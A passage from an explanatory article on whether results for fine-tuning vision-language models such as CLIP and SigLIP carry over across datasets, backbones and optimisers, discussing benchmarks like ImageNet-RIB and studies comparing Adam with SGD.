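| More extensive change | 64.3% | 81.3% | 53.3% |

The cautious version scores about a point higher on ImageNet and about two points lower on cars and galaxies. A plausible explanation is that CLIP already handles ImageNet well, so a large change mainly risks making it worse. CLIP handles galaxies poorly, so a large change there can help more and is likely to do less damage.

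That explanation also predicts when fine-tuning helps at all, which Brahma, Roy and Biswas (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning*, tried to estimate before any training. They compute the average distance $m_T$ between CLIP's text vectors for the different classes, and the average distance $m_V$ between the classes' mean image vectors. Both are small when CLIP can't tell the classes apart. They combine them into one number:

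$$\text{diff}=\frac{1}{m_T}+\frac{1}{m_V}-2$$

For satellite images this is 1.30 and for aircraft 0.73. They then applied MaPLe, a prompt-learning method that adds learned vectors to both encoders. It raised accuracy on the satellite images from 47.7% to 75.5% and lowered it on aircraft from 81.0% to 79.8%. Of their nine datasets, seven improved, by between 10 and 50 points, and two got slightly worse. (Their tests use a small random selection of classes at a time, which is probably why zero-shot CLIP gets 81% on aircraft here and 23% in the standard test.)

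The correlation between this number and zero-shot accuracy is −0.71 over the nine datasets. Three of the nine had no usable class names, so Brahma and colleagues used placeholders and set $m_T$ to 0.1 by hand. On the other six, the correlation is −0.94, which is encouraging, but six datasets is a very small sample.

The two papers use the same aircraft dataset but different numbers of classes and training images, and their results look contradictory. In one, prompt learning does slightly worse than no training, and in the other, the choice of fine-tuning method makes a difference of up to 20 points. Zero-shot CLIP does well with about five classes but poorly with all 100. So the claim that a finding holds on aircraft is incomplete without the number of classes and training images.

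### How both can be true

Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the differences. Suppose A beats B by $D$ points on one dataset, and the difference between them varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of $s$. If you know nothing else, the chance that B wins on another dataset is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-D}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Dropping the noise term from the earlier calculation gives the chance that a lead reverses when only the dataset changes. With $s=3$, a 10-point lead reverses less than 1% of the time and a 1-point lead reverses 41% of the time.

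The nine architectures in ImageNot span 28 points of accuracy on ImageNet, and Recht and colleagues' models span more than 60 (from 21% to 83%). Across ranges that wide, the overall order can't change much if some models gain or lose a few points relative to others on a new dataset. Papers on few-shot fine-tuning often compare methods that are a point or two apart, so a shift of the same size can easily reverse the result.

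Chen, Zhang and colleagues used two few-shot methods for comparison: TaskRes, from the earlier table on unlearning, and Tip-Adapter-F, which stores the training images' vectors and compares new images with them. With one training image per class, TaskRes has the higher average on the seven distant datasets, 36.3% against 35.9%, but Tip-Adapter-F is ahead on four of them. TaskRes leads by 1 to 2 points on skin, tissue and retinas. Tip-Adapter-F leads by about a point on pests and galaxies and by very little on satellite scenes and steel. The difference between the two methods has a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the datasets, so by the formula, a 1-point lead on one of these datasets would reverse on another about 31% of the time. Some of the 1.4 points is noise from the random choice of training images, which the formula doesn't separate from real differences between datasets.

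Large differences tend to hold on other datasets. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues let their method retrain the whole image encoder instead of only its last layer, with 16 images per class, average accuracy fell by 7.0 points on the standard 11 datasets and by 9.2 on the seven distant ones.

The size of the difference can't be the whole explanation, because VGG-16 overcame a 10-point deficit on the wildlife pictures. The studies also differ in where their images come from. Salaudeen and Hardt made ImageNot's classes and labels as unlike ImageNet's as they could, but its pictures still come from the web. If Fang and colleagues are right that ImageNet rankings carry over to web data, you would expect them to carry over to ImageNot. ImageNot shows that the ranking doesn't depend on ImageNet's dog breeds or its clean labels, but it doesn't test whether rankings fail on retina scans.

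The amount of training data may also matter. Each architecture trains on a million images in ImageNot, while Fang and colleagues' datasets have between about 3,000 and 46,000. I'd guess that size matters less than the source of the images, since the earlier studies on web datasets used similarly small training sets and still found strong correlations.

The rankings on ImageNet and ImageNot matched exactly, even for architectures with similar accuracy, but this doesn't show that rankings are reliable when differences are small. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same nine architectures on CIFAR-10 three times each, the error bars of most of the best models overlapped.

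### Rankings of vision-language models

ImageNot trained nine architectures, none of them vision-language models, from scratch on the same images, so a difference in accuracy could only come from the architecture and its training recipe. Vision-language models differ in their pretraining data. In his article, Hardt compares this to an exam for which some students have crammed more than others. A worse model can rank higher because it saw more material like the test, and it may lose that advantage on another test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

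Fang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six of OpenAI's CLIP models, with mixed results. The largest, a ViT-L/14 that takes higher-resolution images, was best on ImageNet and on all six practical datasets, but the order of the smaller models changed between datasets. The ViT-B/16 beat the ResNet-50 by 7 points on ImageNet but scored 63.7 to the ResNet-50's 70.5 on the protein images. The ViT-B/32 beat the ResNet-50 by 3 points on ImageNet and 2 points on skin lesions, but was 4 points worse on the wildlife pictures. OpenAI trained all six models on the same 400 million image-text pairs, so differences in training data can't explain the reversals.

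For zero-shot use, *LOVM* (2023) compares ways of predicting which vision-language model will do best on a given dataset, using only text about the task. Its simplest baseline ranks the models by ImageNet accuracy, so it gives the same ranking for every dataset, although the true ranking varies. Methods that take the text into account predict some of this variation.

A model's scores on other specialised datasets can predict how well it will do on unusual images better than its ImageNet accuracy does. Fang and colleagues tested this on six practical datasets, checking how well a network's average score on the other five predicted its rank on each one. For wildlife pictures, the average had a rank correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ImageNet accuracy. The figures were 0.72 and 0.30 for retina scans, and 0.89 and 0.52 for cassava leaves. The average was a worse guide than ImageNet for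 satellite images and, depending on how they scaled the scores, for skin lesions. If you want to classify tissue slides, results on skin, retinas and microscope images are probably more useful than a leaderboard of everyday photographs.

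## Does a finding on one model hold for another?

Most fine-tuning papers vary the datasets and keep the backbone fixed, usually OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark; Hwang et al., 2024, revised 2026) instead keeps the datasets fixed and varies the model to test how much the backbone matters. It applies the same fine-tuning methods to models with different sizes, architectures and pretraining data, and measures how much accuracy each model gains or loses on datasets other than the one it was fine-tuned on.

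### How ImageNet-RIB works

ImageNet-RIB has eight datasets whose classes come from ImageNet. Five appeared in earlier sections: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The other three are altered copies of ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 photographs researchers normally test on. ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing contain cartoon and drawing versions of the photographs, and ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and weather effects.

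The procedure starts by measuring a model's accuracy on all eight datasets. Next comes fine-tuning on one of them and a second measurement on the other seven. Then the whole thing starts again from the original model with the next dataset. Write $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ for the original model's accuracy on dataset $j$, and $A_i^{(j)}$ for its accuracy on $j$ after fine-tuning on dataset $i$. With $n=8$ datasets, the robustness change from fine-tuning on $i$ is

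$$R_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\left(A_i^{(j)}-A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

The average of the eight $R_i$ gives one number for each combination of model and fine-tuning method.

Take ImageNetV2 as the fine-tuning dataset, and two models with the same ViT-B/16 architecture. The first, the ImageNet-1K model, learned only from ImageNet's labelled photographs. The second is a CLIP model pretrained on LAION's two billion web images, which then had a round of training on ImageNet to give it a classifier for the same 1,000 classes. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights had these effects:

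| Test dataset | ImageNet-1K model, before | After | LAION-2B model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 15.0% | 25.2% | 41.5% | 8.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 38.0% | 41.9% | 68.8% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 28.0% | 29.2% | 55.4% | 12.2% |
| ObjectNet | 33.0% | 37.1% | 51.1% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-Cartoon | 66.2% | 64.7% | 78.2% | 36.6% |
| ImageNet-Drawing | 39.1% | 40.4% | 58.4% | 12.2% |
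| ImageNet-C | 56.0% | 57.4% | 63.0% | 24.5% |

The seven changes for the ImageNet-1K model add up to 20.6 points, so its robustness change is $20.6/7=+2.9$. For the LAION-2B model they add up to −276.1, which gives −39.4. The LAION-2B model outperformed the other model on every dataset before fine-tuning but did worse on all of them afterward. It correctly classified all of the ImageNetV2 images it trained on, so it did learn its new task. But its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 85.5% to 59.0%, while the other model's barely changed.

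### The same methods on different backbones

Averaged over all eight fine-tuning datasets, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on other datasets by 1.3 points for the ImageNet-1K model and lowered it by 38.1 points for the LAION-2B model, though the size of the drop depends strongly on the optimiser. Random variation between runs can't explain the difference. When Hwang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the average changes were +1.4 and −38.2 points, with standard errors below 0.1.

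The table compares five methods on four ViT-B/16 models. The ImageNet-21K model was trained on 14 million labelled photographs. The method in the last row averages the weights of the original model, the ordinary fine-tuned model, and two models that Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned with penalties against forgetting.

| Fine-tuning method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | OpenAI CLIP | LAION-2B CLIP |
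|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| Equal average of original and fine-tuned weights | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Equal average of four models | +3.9 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |

The best method depends on the backbone. Averaging the weights of four models is best for both models pretrained on labelled photographs, and linear probing is best for both CLIP models. Someone who tested only the ImageNet-1K model would recommend averaging weights, which is 18 points worse than the best method on the LAION-2B model. Linear probing isn't a safe default either, because on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet it was the worst method tested, at −11.2, while averaging the original and fine-tuned weights gave +1.2.

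Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally worked well for Wortsman and colleagues, but they had fine-tuned CLIP on all of ImageNet, and the datasets here are much smaller. For the LAION-2B model, a mix of 90% original and 10% fine-tuned weights worked better, cutting the loss from 21.6 points to 2.4. Hwang and colleagues chose this ratio using the test results, so the estimate is optimistic. For the ImageNet-1K model, the best share of original weights was 40%, so the usual recommendation of 50% is about right for that model but far too low for the LAION-2B model.

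Robustness change counts only accuracy on the other datasets, so it doesn't measure how well a model learns the new task. Leaving the LAION-2B model unchanged gives a robustness change of exactly zero, which beats every method in the table, but the model learns nothing about the new task. Linear probing comes close to leaving the model unchanged. With the LAION-2B model, it reached 77% accuracy on the ImageNet-A images it was trained on, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 100%. Someone who cares mainly about the new task may prefer a method with a worse robustness change.

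The biggest contribution to the ImageNet-1K model's average of +1.3 comes from fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, which gives +5.9. But ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing all derive from the same photographs, so a model fine-tuned on ImageNet-C has already trained on versions of the images in the other two, with their labels. Its accuracy rose by 26 points on the cartoons and 31 on the drawings, and fell by about 3 points on average on the five other datasets. Without those two gains, the average over the remaining 54 pairs of datasets is +0.3. Fine-tuning in the other direction, on the cartoons, lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by 4.7 points. So ordinary fine-tuning probably changes the ImageNet-1K model's robustness little, which is still very different from a loss of 38 points.

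The main comparison covers 15 models. Eleven were pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs, and these include small and large transformers and two ResNets. Ordinary fine-tuning changed their robustness by between −5.5 and +1.3 points. The other four started as CLIP models, and their robustness fell by between 28.7 and 38.1 points. Someone who tested only the first eleven could have reported that the result holds across sizes and architectures, and still have been wrong about CLIP by about 30 points.

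### Starting from the zero-shot classifier

The CLIP models above all had that extra round of training on ImageNet. In a second version of the benchmark, Hwang and colleagues skipped this step and used the zero-shot classifier. This version includes more vision-language models, among them SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The table gives the average accuracy on datasets other than the fine-tuning one:

| Model | Pretraining data | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning |
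|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-100M | 38.6% | 31.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 42.6% | 18.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 48.7% | 15.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 48.8% | 16.3% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 50.2% | 19.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 53.5% | 16.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-Base | LAION-2B | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 60.6% | 39.3% |
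| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | WebLI | 59.3% | 33.6% |

At size ViT-B/16, the LAION-2B model is 3.3 points more accurate than the LAION-400M model before fine-tuning and 2.9 points less accurate afterwards. At ViT-B/32, fine-tuning reverses the whole ranking, so that models pretrained on more data go from being more accurate to being less accurate. The zero-shot ranking of these models is therefore misleading for someone who plans to fine-tune with these training settings. Hwang and colleagues also fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 models on StanfordCars, whose 196 car models aren't ImageNet classes. Average accuracy on the eight ImageNet variants fell from 38.6% to 28.6% for LAION-100M, and from 48.7% to 4.8% for LAION-2B.

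They read this as an effect of pretraining scale, and within one architecture the LAION results fit. But ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, lost 17 points after pretraining on the same LAION-2B data that left the ViT-B/16 with a loss of 37. Architecture therefore matters about as much as the amount of data. (The starting figures for ConvNeXt and for the LAION-100M model may be two or three points too high, because their accuracies on ImageNet-Drawing are identical to those on ImageNetV2, which looks like a copying error. Correcting this would make their losses even smaller.)

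SigLIP lost 21 points, considerably less than any CLIP model at size ViT-B/16, and ended more than 20 points ahead of them. SigLIP 2 lost 26, but that figure is less reliable. Hwang and colleagues measured SigLIP 2's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet as 69.7%, while Tschannen and colleagues reported 78.2% at the same size. For the first SigLIP, the figures agree almost exactly (76.1% and 76.2%). Something in the set-up, perhaps the wording or processing of the text, probably didn't suit SigLIP 2.

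The ranking of methods changes here too. Visual prompting, which adds a single learned pattern of pixels to every image and leaves the model's weights unchanged, was the best of eight methods for the LAION-2B ViT-B/16, where it lost 10.2 points. For SigLIP it was the second worst and lost 26.7 points, more than ordinary fine-tuning did. The best method for SigLIP was elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the weights that matter most for what the model already does. It lost only 1.9 points. Low-rank fine-tuning, which looked harmless in the first version of the benchmark, lowered the LAION-2B ViT-B/16's accuracy by 52.5 points, from 53.5% to about 1%, but lowered the LAION-2B ViT-B/32's by only 19.4 points. Differences that large between near-identical models suggest that the training broke down in some cases.

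Hwang and colleagues ruled out a few explanations for why the CLIP models lose so much. Unusual image styles are not the cause, because the LAION-2B model lost 32.5 points on ImageNet-R after fine-tuning on ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs, while the ImageNet-1K model lost 2.9 points after the same training. Those photographs were also not very new to the LAION-2B model, which had already trained on over a million photographs of the same classes. One layer in the sixth block of the network changed far more in the CLIP models than in the others, but freezing it during fine-tuning increased the drop from 38.1 to 50.1 points. CLIP models did lose more when the fine-tuning dataset had fewer images per class. The underlying mechanism is still unknown, so nobody can predict whether a new backbone will behave like CLIP or like the ImageNet-1K model.

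### A weakness of CLIP that SigLIP mostly lacks

The same question applies when a paper reports that a model can't do something, not only when it reports a gain. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, tested whether vision-language models can recognise abstract shapes, using recordings of a game from psychology. One player describes one of twelve tangrams, which are black figures assembled from the same seven pieces, and another player picks it out. The descriptions are informal and often fanciful, such as "lady facing right diamond head". Bingham took 991 first descriptions and had each model choose the tangram whose image vector was most similar to the text vector. Guessing would be right 8.3% of the time, and people are right about 77% of the time.

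OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 got 17.8%. Bingham tried to improve this by adding the words "tangram" and "silhouette" to the sentence, which lowered accuracy to 12.4%, and by showing the model each figure in four rotations, which lowered it to 15.2%. He then tested CLIP on KiloGram, a collection of 1,013 tangrams with their own descriptions, where it got 20.6% when choosing among twelve at a time. This is a solid finding by the standards of the previous section, because the weakness persists across two datasets and several wordings.

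But it doesn't hold across model families. On the original twelve figures, the SigLIP base model got 31.9% and the large one got 39.5%. CLIP models trained on LAION got about 15%, slightly worse than OpenAI's. Making the model larger helped SigLIP and OpenAI's CLIP, which reached 26.2% at size L/14, but it didn't help the LAION models, so the benefit of a bigger model also depends on the family.

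Bingham's experiments can't show what SigLIP does differently, since it has another training objective and other pretraining data, and cuts the image into smaller patches than CLIP ViT-B/32 does. Patch size alone is an unlikely explanation, because CLIP L/14 has smaller patches than the SigLIP base model and still scored 6 points lower. SigLIP's result also rests on only twelve figures. Bingham didn't run it on KiloGram, so its lead over CLIP might be smaller with other shapes. And 39.5% is still about half of what people achieve. (The strongest rival to SigLIP was an older kind of program that searches the web for pictures matching the description and compares their outlines with the tangrams. It did about as well as the large SigLIP model, with no learned image encoder.)

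### A weakness that SigLIP shares

Repeating a test on SigLIP after CLIP doesn't always reveal that a weakness is specific to a kind of model. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, used a test with pairs of nearly identical photographs, such as one with a mug to the left of a plate and one with the mug to the right. The model has to match each photograph to one of two captions that differ only in the words "left" and "right".

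They compared CLIP's largest model with LLaVA-1.5, a generative vision-language model that contains the same CLIP image encoder. LLaVA's developers kept that encoder frozen, so both models start from exactly the same processing of the picture. CLIP chose between captions by cosine similarity, as usual. For the generative model, Li, Koh and Du asked whether the figure shows the caption and used the probability of the answer "Yes" as the score. These are the results for left and right on one of the test's two sets of photographs:

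| Model | Single photographs right | Both photographs of a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-L/16 | 50.0% | 1.9% |
| EVA-CLIP | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |

The CLIP-type models are far below chance on pairs because they hardly respond to the difference between the two photographs. A model that ranks the caption with "left" first for both photographs always gets one of the two right, so it scores 50% on single photographs and 0% on pairs.

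LLaVA succeeds here using CLIP's image encoder, so that encoder keeps information about position, and CLIP's way of comparing the picture with the caption fails to extract it. Someone who tested only CLIP, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP could wrongly conclude that CLIP's encoder discards this information, because all three models fail in the same way despite coming from three groups, with different pretraining data and two different objectives.

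Li, Koh and Du then looked for the part that makes the difference. Training data turned out not to be enough. They trained CLIP further on LLaVA's own data, adding captions with "left" and "right" swapped as wrong answers, and it still scored 50.5% on single photographs. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with a stronger one built from a large language model didn't help either. What mattered a lot was how much of the encoder's output the model receives. CLIP compares the caption with one vector for the whole picture, while LLaVA's language model receives 576 vectors, one for each patch of the image. When Li, Koh and Du retrained LLaVA with only the single vector, its accuracy on pairs fell from 68.9% to 8.7%. (The 68.9% is lower than the 93.2% in the table because it comes from their own cheaper reproduction of LLaVA.)

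They also found that a model doesn't have to generate text to do well, since generative models still beat CLIP after being converted into CLIP-type models. So it would also be too broad to conclude that generative models can do this and CLIP-type models can't.

The advantage of generative models over CLIP varies with the task and the generative model. When tested on whether one object is in front of or behind another, LLaVA got 52.9% of pairs right and CLIP got 7.8%. Phi-3-V, a smaller generative model with the same frozen CLIP encoder as LLaVA, got 26.5%, about the same as guessing. A study that tested only CLIP and Phi-3-V on this task would have found that neither could solve it. On NaturalBench, a set of photographs and captions that are hard to match, LLaVA's lead over CLIP was only 4 points.

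### A gain that carried over and shrank

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, report a case where the result did hold on other backbones. Their method repairs a model after fine-tuning. It starts from a finished fine-tuned model, such as CLIP with CoOp's learned vectors, and continues training to recover what the model lost. In the case of CoOp, call the original class vectors $w_0$, CoOp's class vectors $w_1$ and the new ones $w$. The continued training looks for the $w$ that makes this sum small:

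$$L(w)+\lambda\lVert w-w_0\rVert^2+\beta\,\overline{L\big(w_1+\alpha(w-w_1)\big)}$$

The first term is the error on the training images. The second penalises distance from CLIP's original vectors. Without it, accuracy on new classes collapses. The third is the average error at several points on the straight line between CoOp's solution and the new one. The bar denotes this average, taken over values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Keeping the error low along the whole line is meant to preserve what CoOp learned.

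The main experiments use CLIP ViT-B/16, but Wang and colleagues also ran the base-to-new test, on all 11 datasets, with a larger CLIP and two sizes of SigLIP 2. The table gives CoOp's harmonic mean and the changes from continued training, in points:

| Backbone | CoOp alone | Change in harmonic mean | Change on base classes | Change on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 71.7 | +5.6 | −1.9 | +10.8 |
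| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 80.2 | +1.9 | −0.7 | +4.0 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 78.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 82.4 | +1.3 | +1.5 | +1.1 |

MERGETUNE improves on CoOp on all four backbones, so that finding holds across changes in data, objective and size. The gain is 5.6 points on only one backbone, and between a quarter and a third of that on the other three.

Part of the shrinkage may come from the baseline. Wang and colleagues probably copied CoOp's averages for CLIP ViT-B/16 from Zhou and colleagues' 2022 paper, since the numbers match to two decimals. Cui and colleagues' overview reports a higher figure for CoOp on new classes, and the gain would be much smaller against that figure.

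The last two columns show that MERGETUNE's gains fall on different classes depending on the model. On the CLIP models, it loses a little accuracy on base classes and regains a lot on new ones, as you'd expect if it recovers forgotten knowledge. On SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, most of the gain is on the base classes, which CoOp had just trained on. Recovering forgotten knowledge can't easily explain that. A simpler explanation is that CoOp hadn't finished learning the base classes and the extra training helped.

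The individual datasets support this. With SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, MERGETUNE gained almost nothing on ImageNet, pets, cars, food and everyday objects. Its largest gain, 6.6 points in the harmonic mean, came on satellite images, where CoOp had done badly. After training on satellite images from the base classes, CoOp classified those classes with 92.2% accuracy on CLIP ViT-B/16 but only 56.8% on SigLIP 2, even though SigLIP 2 is much better on ImageNet.

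The first section asked what CoOp's result on CLIP implies for someone who wants to sort satellite photographs with SigLIP 2. CoOp's learned vectors work far less well on SigLIP 2 than on CLIP for this task, at least with the training recipe developed for CLIP. A learning rate and training length chosen for SigLIP 2 might give a better result. The comparison includes no figure for SigLIP 2 without this training, so it doesn't show whether the vectors helped or hurt.

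### Choosing a second backbone

A second backbone helps to separate a method's average gain $\mu$ from the model effect $b_m$, but it helps less if the two backbones have a lot in common. Suppose the model effect has a part shared by all members of a family, with a variance of 7, and a part specific to each model, with a variance of 2. Together they give the standard deviation of 3 points assumed in the earlier worked example. With one model, the choice of model adds 3 points of uncertainty about $\mu$. Adding a second model from the same family reduces this to $\sqrt{7+2/2}\approx2.8$, and adding one from another family reduces it to $\sqrt{9/2}\approx2.1$. Testing ten models from one family only reduces it to 2.7, because the family's shared part doesn't average out.

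The numbers are invented, but results for CLIP models trained on the same data do often look alike. Wang and colleagues also applied MERGETUNE to CLIP after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. The method raised average accuracy on five shifted datasets by 8.6 points for ViT-B/16 and by 8.4 for ViT-B/32. The two models share their pretraining data and objective, so the second result adds little evidence beyond the first.

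If a finding also holds on a larger CLIP model trained on the same data, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is general, but a gain that disappears on such a similar model is unlikely to be general. MERGETUNE's gain, for example, shrank from 5.6 points to 1.9 on CLIP ViT-L/14, so the problem was already visible without testing SigLIP 2. Testing a larger CLIP model is an easy first step, since code that works for one CLIP model usually works for another.

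CLIP models trained on LAION differ from OpenAI's in training data but not in objective, and their results were similar in two tests. They did as badly as OpenAI's models in the tangram test, and in the first version of ImageNet-RIB, OpenAI's model lost 38.0 points and the LAION-2B model lost 38.1. SigLIP differs in both data and objective, and its results differed from those of OpenAI's models in both the tangram test and the zero-shot version of ImageNet-RIB.

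The best choice of second model depends on why you think the result might not carry over. A method that works by undoing the damage from fine-tuning is best tested on a backbone that fine-tuning damages less. If a paper claims that the image encoder can't represent something, a generative model with the same encoder is a more useful comparison than SigLIP, which could give the same result as CLIP for the wrong reason, as it did on left and right.

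Testing a backbone that differs in many ways can show whether a result carries over, but if it doesn't, the reason is hard to identify. SigLIP's better tangram scores, for example, could come from its objective or its data, and separating the two would require changing one thing at a time. The LAION-trained CLIP models at OpenAI's sizes come close to changing only the data, and LLaVA, with its frozen encoder, changes only what happens after the image encoder.

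A new backbone also needs its own set-up before a failure on it means much. The 69.7% for SigLIP 2 in ImageNet-RIB and CoOp's 56.8% on satellite images may both reflect settings carried over from CLIP more than the model itself. An easy precaution is to reproduce the backbone's published zero-shot accuracy before fine-tuning it, and to delay the comparison if the numbers don't match.

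## What if studies share the same training choices?

A method's gain can depend on the optimiser, the learning rate (the number that scales each weight update) and the number of passes over the training images, as well as on the dataset and the backbone. If these training choices are the same in every study, adding datasets can't show how much the gain depends on those choices.

Suppose gains vary with a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets, as in the earlier worked example, and 4 points across training recipes. With one recipe, testing on 11 datasets leaves an uncertainty of $\sqrt{25/11+16}\approx4.3$ points about the average gain, and testing on a thousand only lowers it to 4.0. Adding a second recipe on the same 11 datasets lowers it to 3.2.

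### The case against full fine-tuning

Researchers working on few-shot CLIP had long agreed that full fine-tuning fails, and they usually attributed the failure to overfitting. The CoOp paper states, "Obviously, fine-tuning the image encoder does not work well in low-shot regimes". Mrabah and colleagues collected several such statements and suspected that the optimiser was responsible, since experiments in this field often use Adam or the closely related AdamW.

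They trained all of CLIP's weights on the 11 standard datasets, with three backbones and five training set sizes, from 1 to 16 images per class. Every run used 30 passes over the images and a learning rate of 0.0001, and only the optimiser changed. The table shows average accuracy over the 11 datasets, with plain gradient descent under its usual abbreviation, SGD:

| Backbone | No training | Adam, 1 image | SGD, 1 image | Adam, 16 images | SGD, 16 images |
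|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.2% | 8.8% | 67.7% | 35.0% | 79.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.1% | 10.3% | 72.8% | 31.1% | 83.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | 71.3% | 18.1% | 78.3% | 48.1% | 86.9% |

Full fine-tuning with Adam did worse than zero-shot CLIP in 163 of the 165 combinations of dataset, backbone and training set size. The two exceptions were both on the flowers dataset with 16 images per class. Full fine-tuning with SGD did better than zero-shot CLIP in all 165. A researcher who ran only Adam would have had 163 results supporting the wrong conclusion that full fine-tuning does harm.

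On average, SGD beat the lighter methods at every training set size and on every backbone, but sometimes only by a small margin. With ViT-B/32 and one image per class, SGD reached 67.7%, while a method from the same laboratory that updates only 0.1% of the weights reached 66.5%. Most of the lighter methods used Adam, so the optimiser may have affected their scores too.

The result also weakens the argument that lighter methods train faster. With 16 images per class on the scenes dataset, full fine-tuning with SGD took 20 minutes, low-rank fine-tuning took 19 and CoOp took 78. Low-rank fine-tuning still needs about half as much memory as full fine-tuning, counting weights, gradients and optimiser state.

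### Why Adam's steps were too long

SGD moves each weight by the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient, the number that shows how strongly the error reacts to that weight. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the weight by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) is meant to give each weight a step suited to the usual size of its gradient.

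In a hypothetical example, a weight's gradient averages 1 over a large dataset but varies a lot from batch to batch, so $\sqrt{v}$ is 3 and Adam moves the weight by a third of $\eta$. With only a few images, the batches hardly differ, so the estimate of $\sqrt{v}$ is 1 and Adam moves the weight by $\eta$, three times as far.

Mrabah and colleagues measured this on satellite images, pets and textures, with one image per class. Before any training, $v$ was smaller than its full-data value for both encoders on all three datasets, which made the step about three times too long. The problem can get worse during training because the gradients shrink as the model fits its few images. SGD's steps shrink with them, but Adam divides $m$ by $\sqrt{v}$, and since both shrink, its steps can stay long.

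To check that step length was the cause, they multiplied Adam's learning rate by a constant, chosen so that its first step was as long as SGD's. Here are the average accuracies on six datasets with CLIP and four with SigLIP:

| | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 14.51% | 38.88% |
| Adam, first step matched to SGD's | 76.03% | 76.60% |
| SGD | 74.93% | 76.28% |

The one change removed the whole deficit on both model families, and the matched Adam was slightly ahead of SGD. Lowering Adam's learning rate or increasing it gradually at the start also worked. Adding the running average $m$ to SGD made almost no difference, so this half of Adam is harmless. AdamW still collapsed at all three strengths of weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero. Shampoo and SOAP, more elaborate optimisers that also rescale the gradient, collapsed or stayed far below SGD.

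The matching experiment is strong evidence that the steps were too long, but weaker evidence that the small number of images was the cause. On the first step, $m$ equals the gradient and $v$ equals its square, so Adam moves nearly every weight by $\eta$, however many images the training set has. At the same learning rate, Adam's first step was 82 times as long as SGD's on satellite images, 126 times on textures and 213 times on pets. Most of that gap comes from the difference between the two optimizers' formulas, and the threefold error from the small sample contributes much less.

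This also explains an apparent contradiction in the results. Mrabah and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.00001 on textures and human actions, and SGD beat Adam at every one. But to match SGD's first step at 0.0001, Adam would need a learning rate between about 0.0000005 and 0.0000012 on the three datasets they measured, far below the lowest rate they tried. The same learning rate produces very different first steps in the two optimisers, so giving both 0.0001 does not treat them equally.

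SGD can also overfit. Mrabah and colleagues measured the error at points along a straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. On satellite images and pets, the error on the full data was lowest about 86% of the way. On textures, the test error was lowest at 70%, so training had gone too far. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, as Wortsman and colleagues did, might therefore help here too.

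### The opposite result in ImageNet-RIB

In the previous section, ordinary fine-tuning on one ImageNet variant cost the LAION-2B model 38.1 points of average accuracy on seven others. All those runs used SGD with a learning rate of 0.001, which is standard for ImageNet classifiers. Researchers who fine-tune CLIP more often use AdamW with a learning rate around 0.00001. Hwang and colleagues repeated the test that way, and also with AdamW at 0.001. The table gives the robustness change for the LAION-2B model in its two versions:

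| Optimiser and learning rate | With the classifier trained on ImageNet | With the zero-shot classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, 0.001 | −38.1 | −37.4 |
| AdamW, 0.001 | −56.1 | −52.1 |
| AdamW, 0.00001 | −4.8 | −2.6 |

With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the model still got over 99% of its training images right, so it didn't avoid damage by failing to learn. At 0.001, it was damaged and also learned its training images poorly. The version with the zero-shot classifier got only 51% of them right.

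The difference between backbones also depends on the training recipe. Under SGD, the ImageNet-1K model gained 1.3 points of robustness, a change 39 points better than the LAION-2B model's. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001, the robustness of the models pretrained on labelled photographs changed by at most three points, and the lead shrank to 8 points at most. With AdamW at 0.001, these models also lost robustness, by 30 and 49 points.

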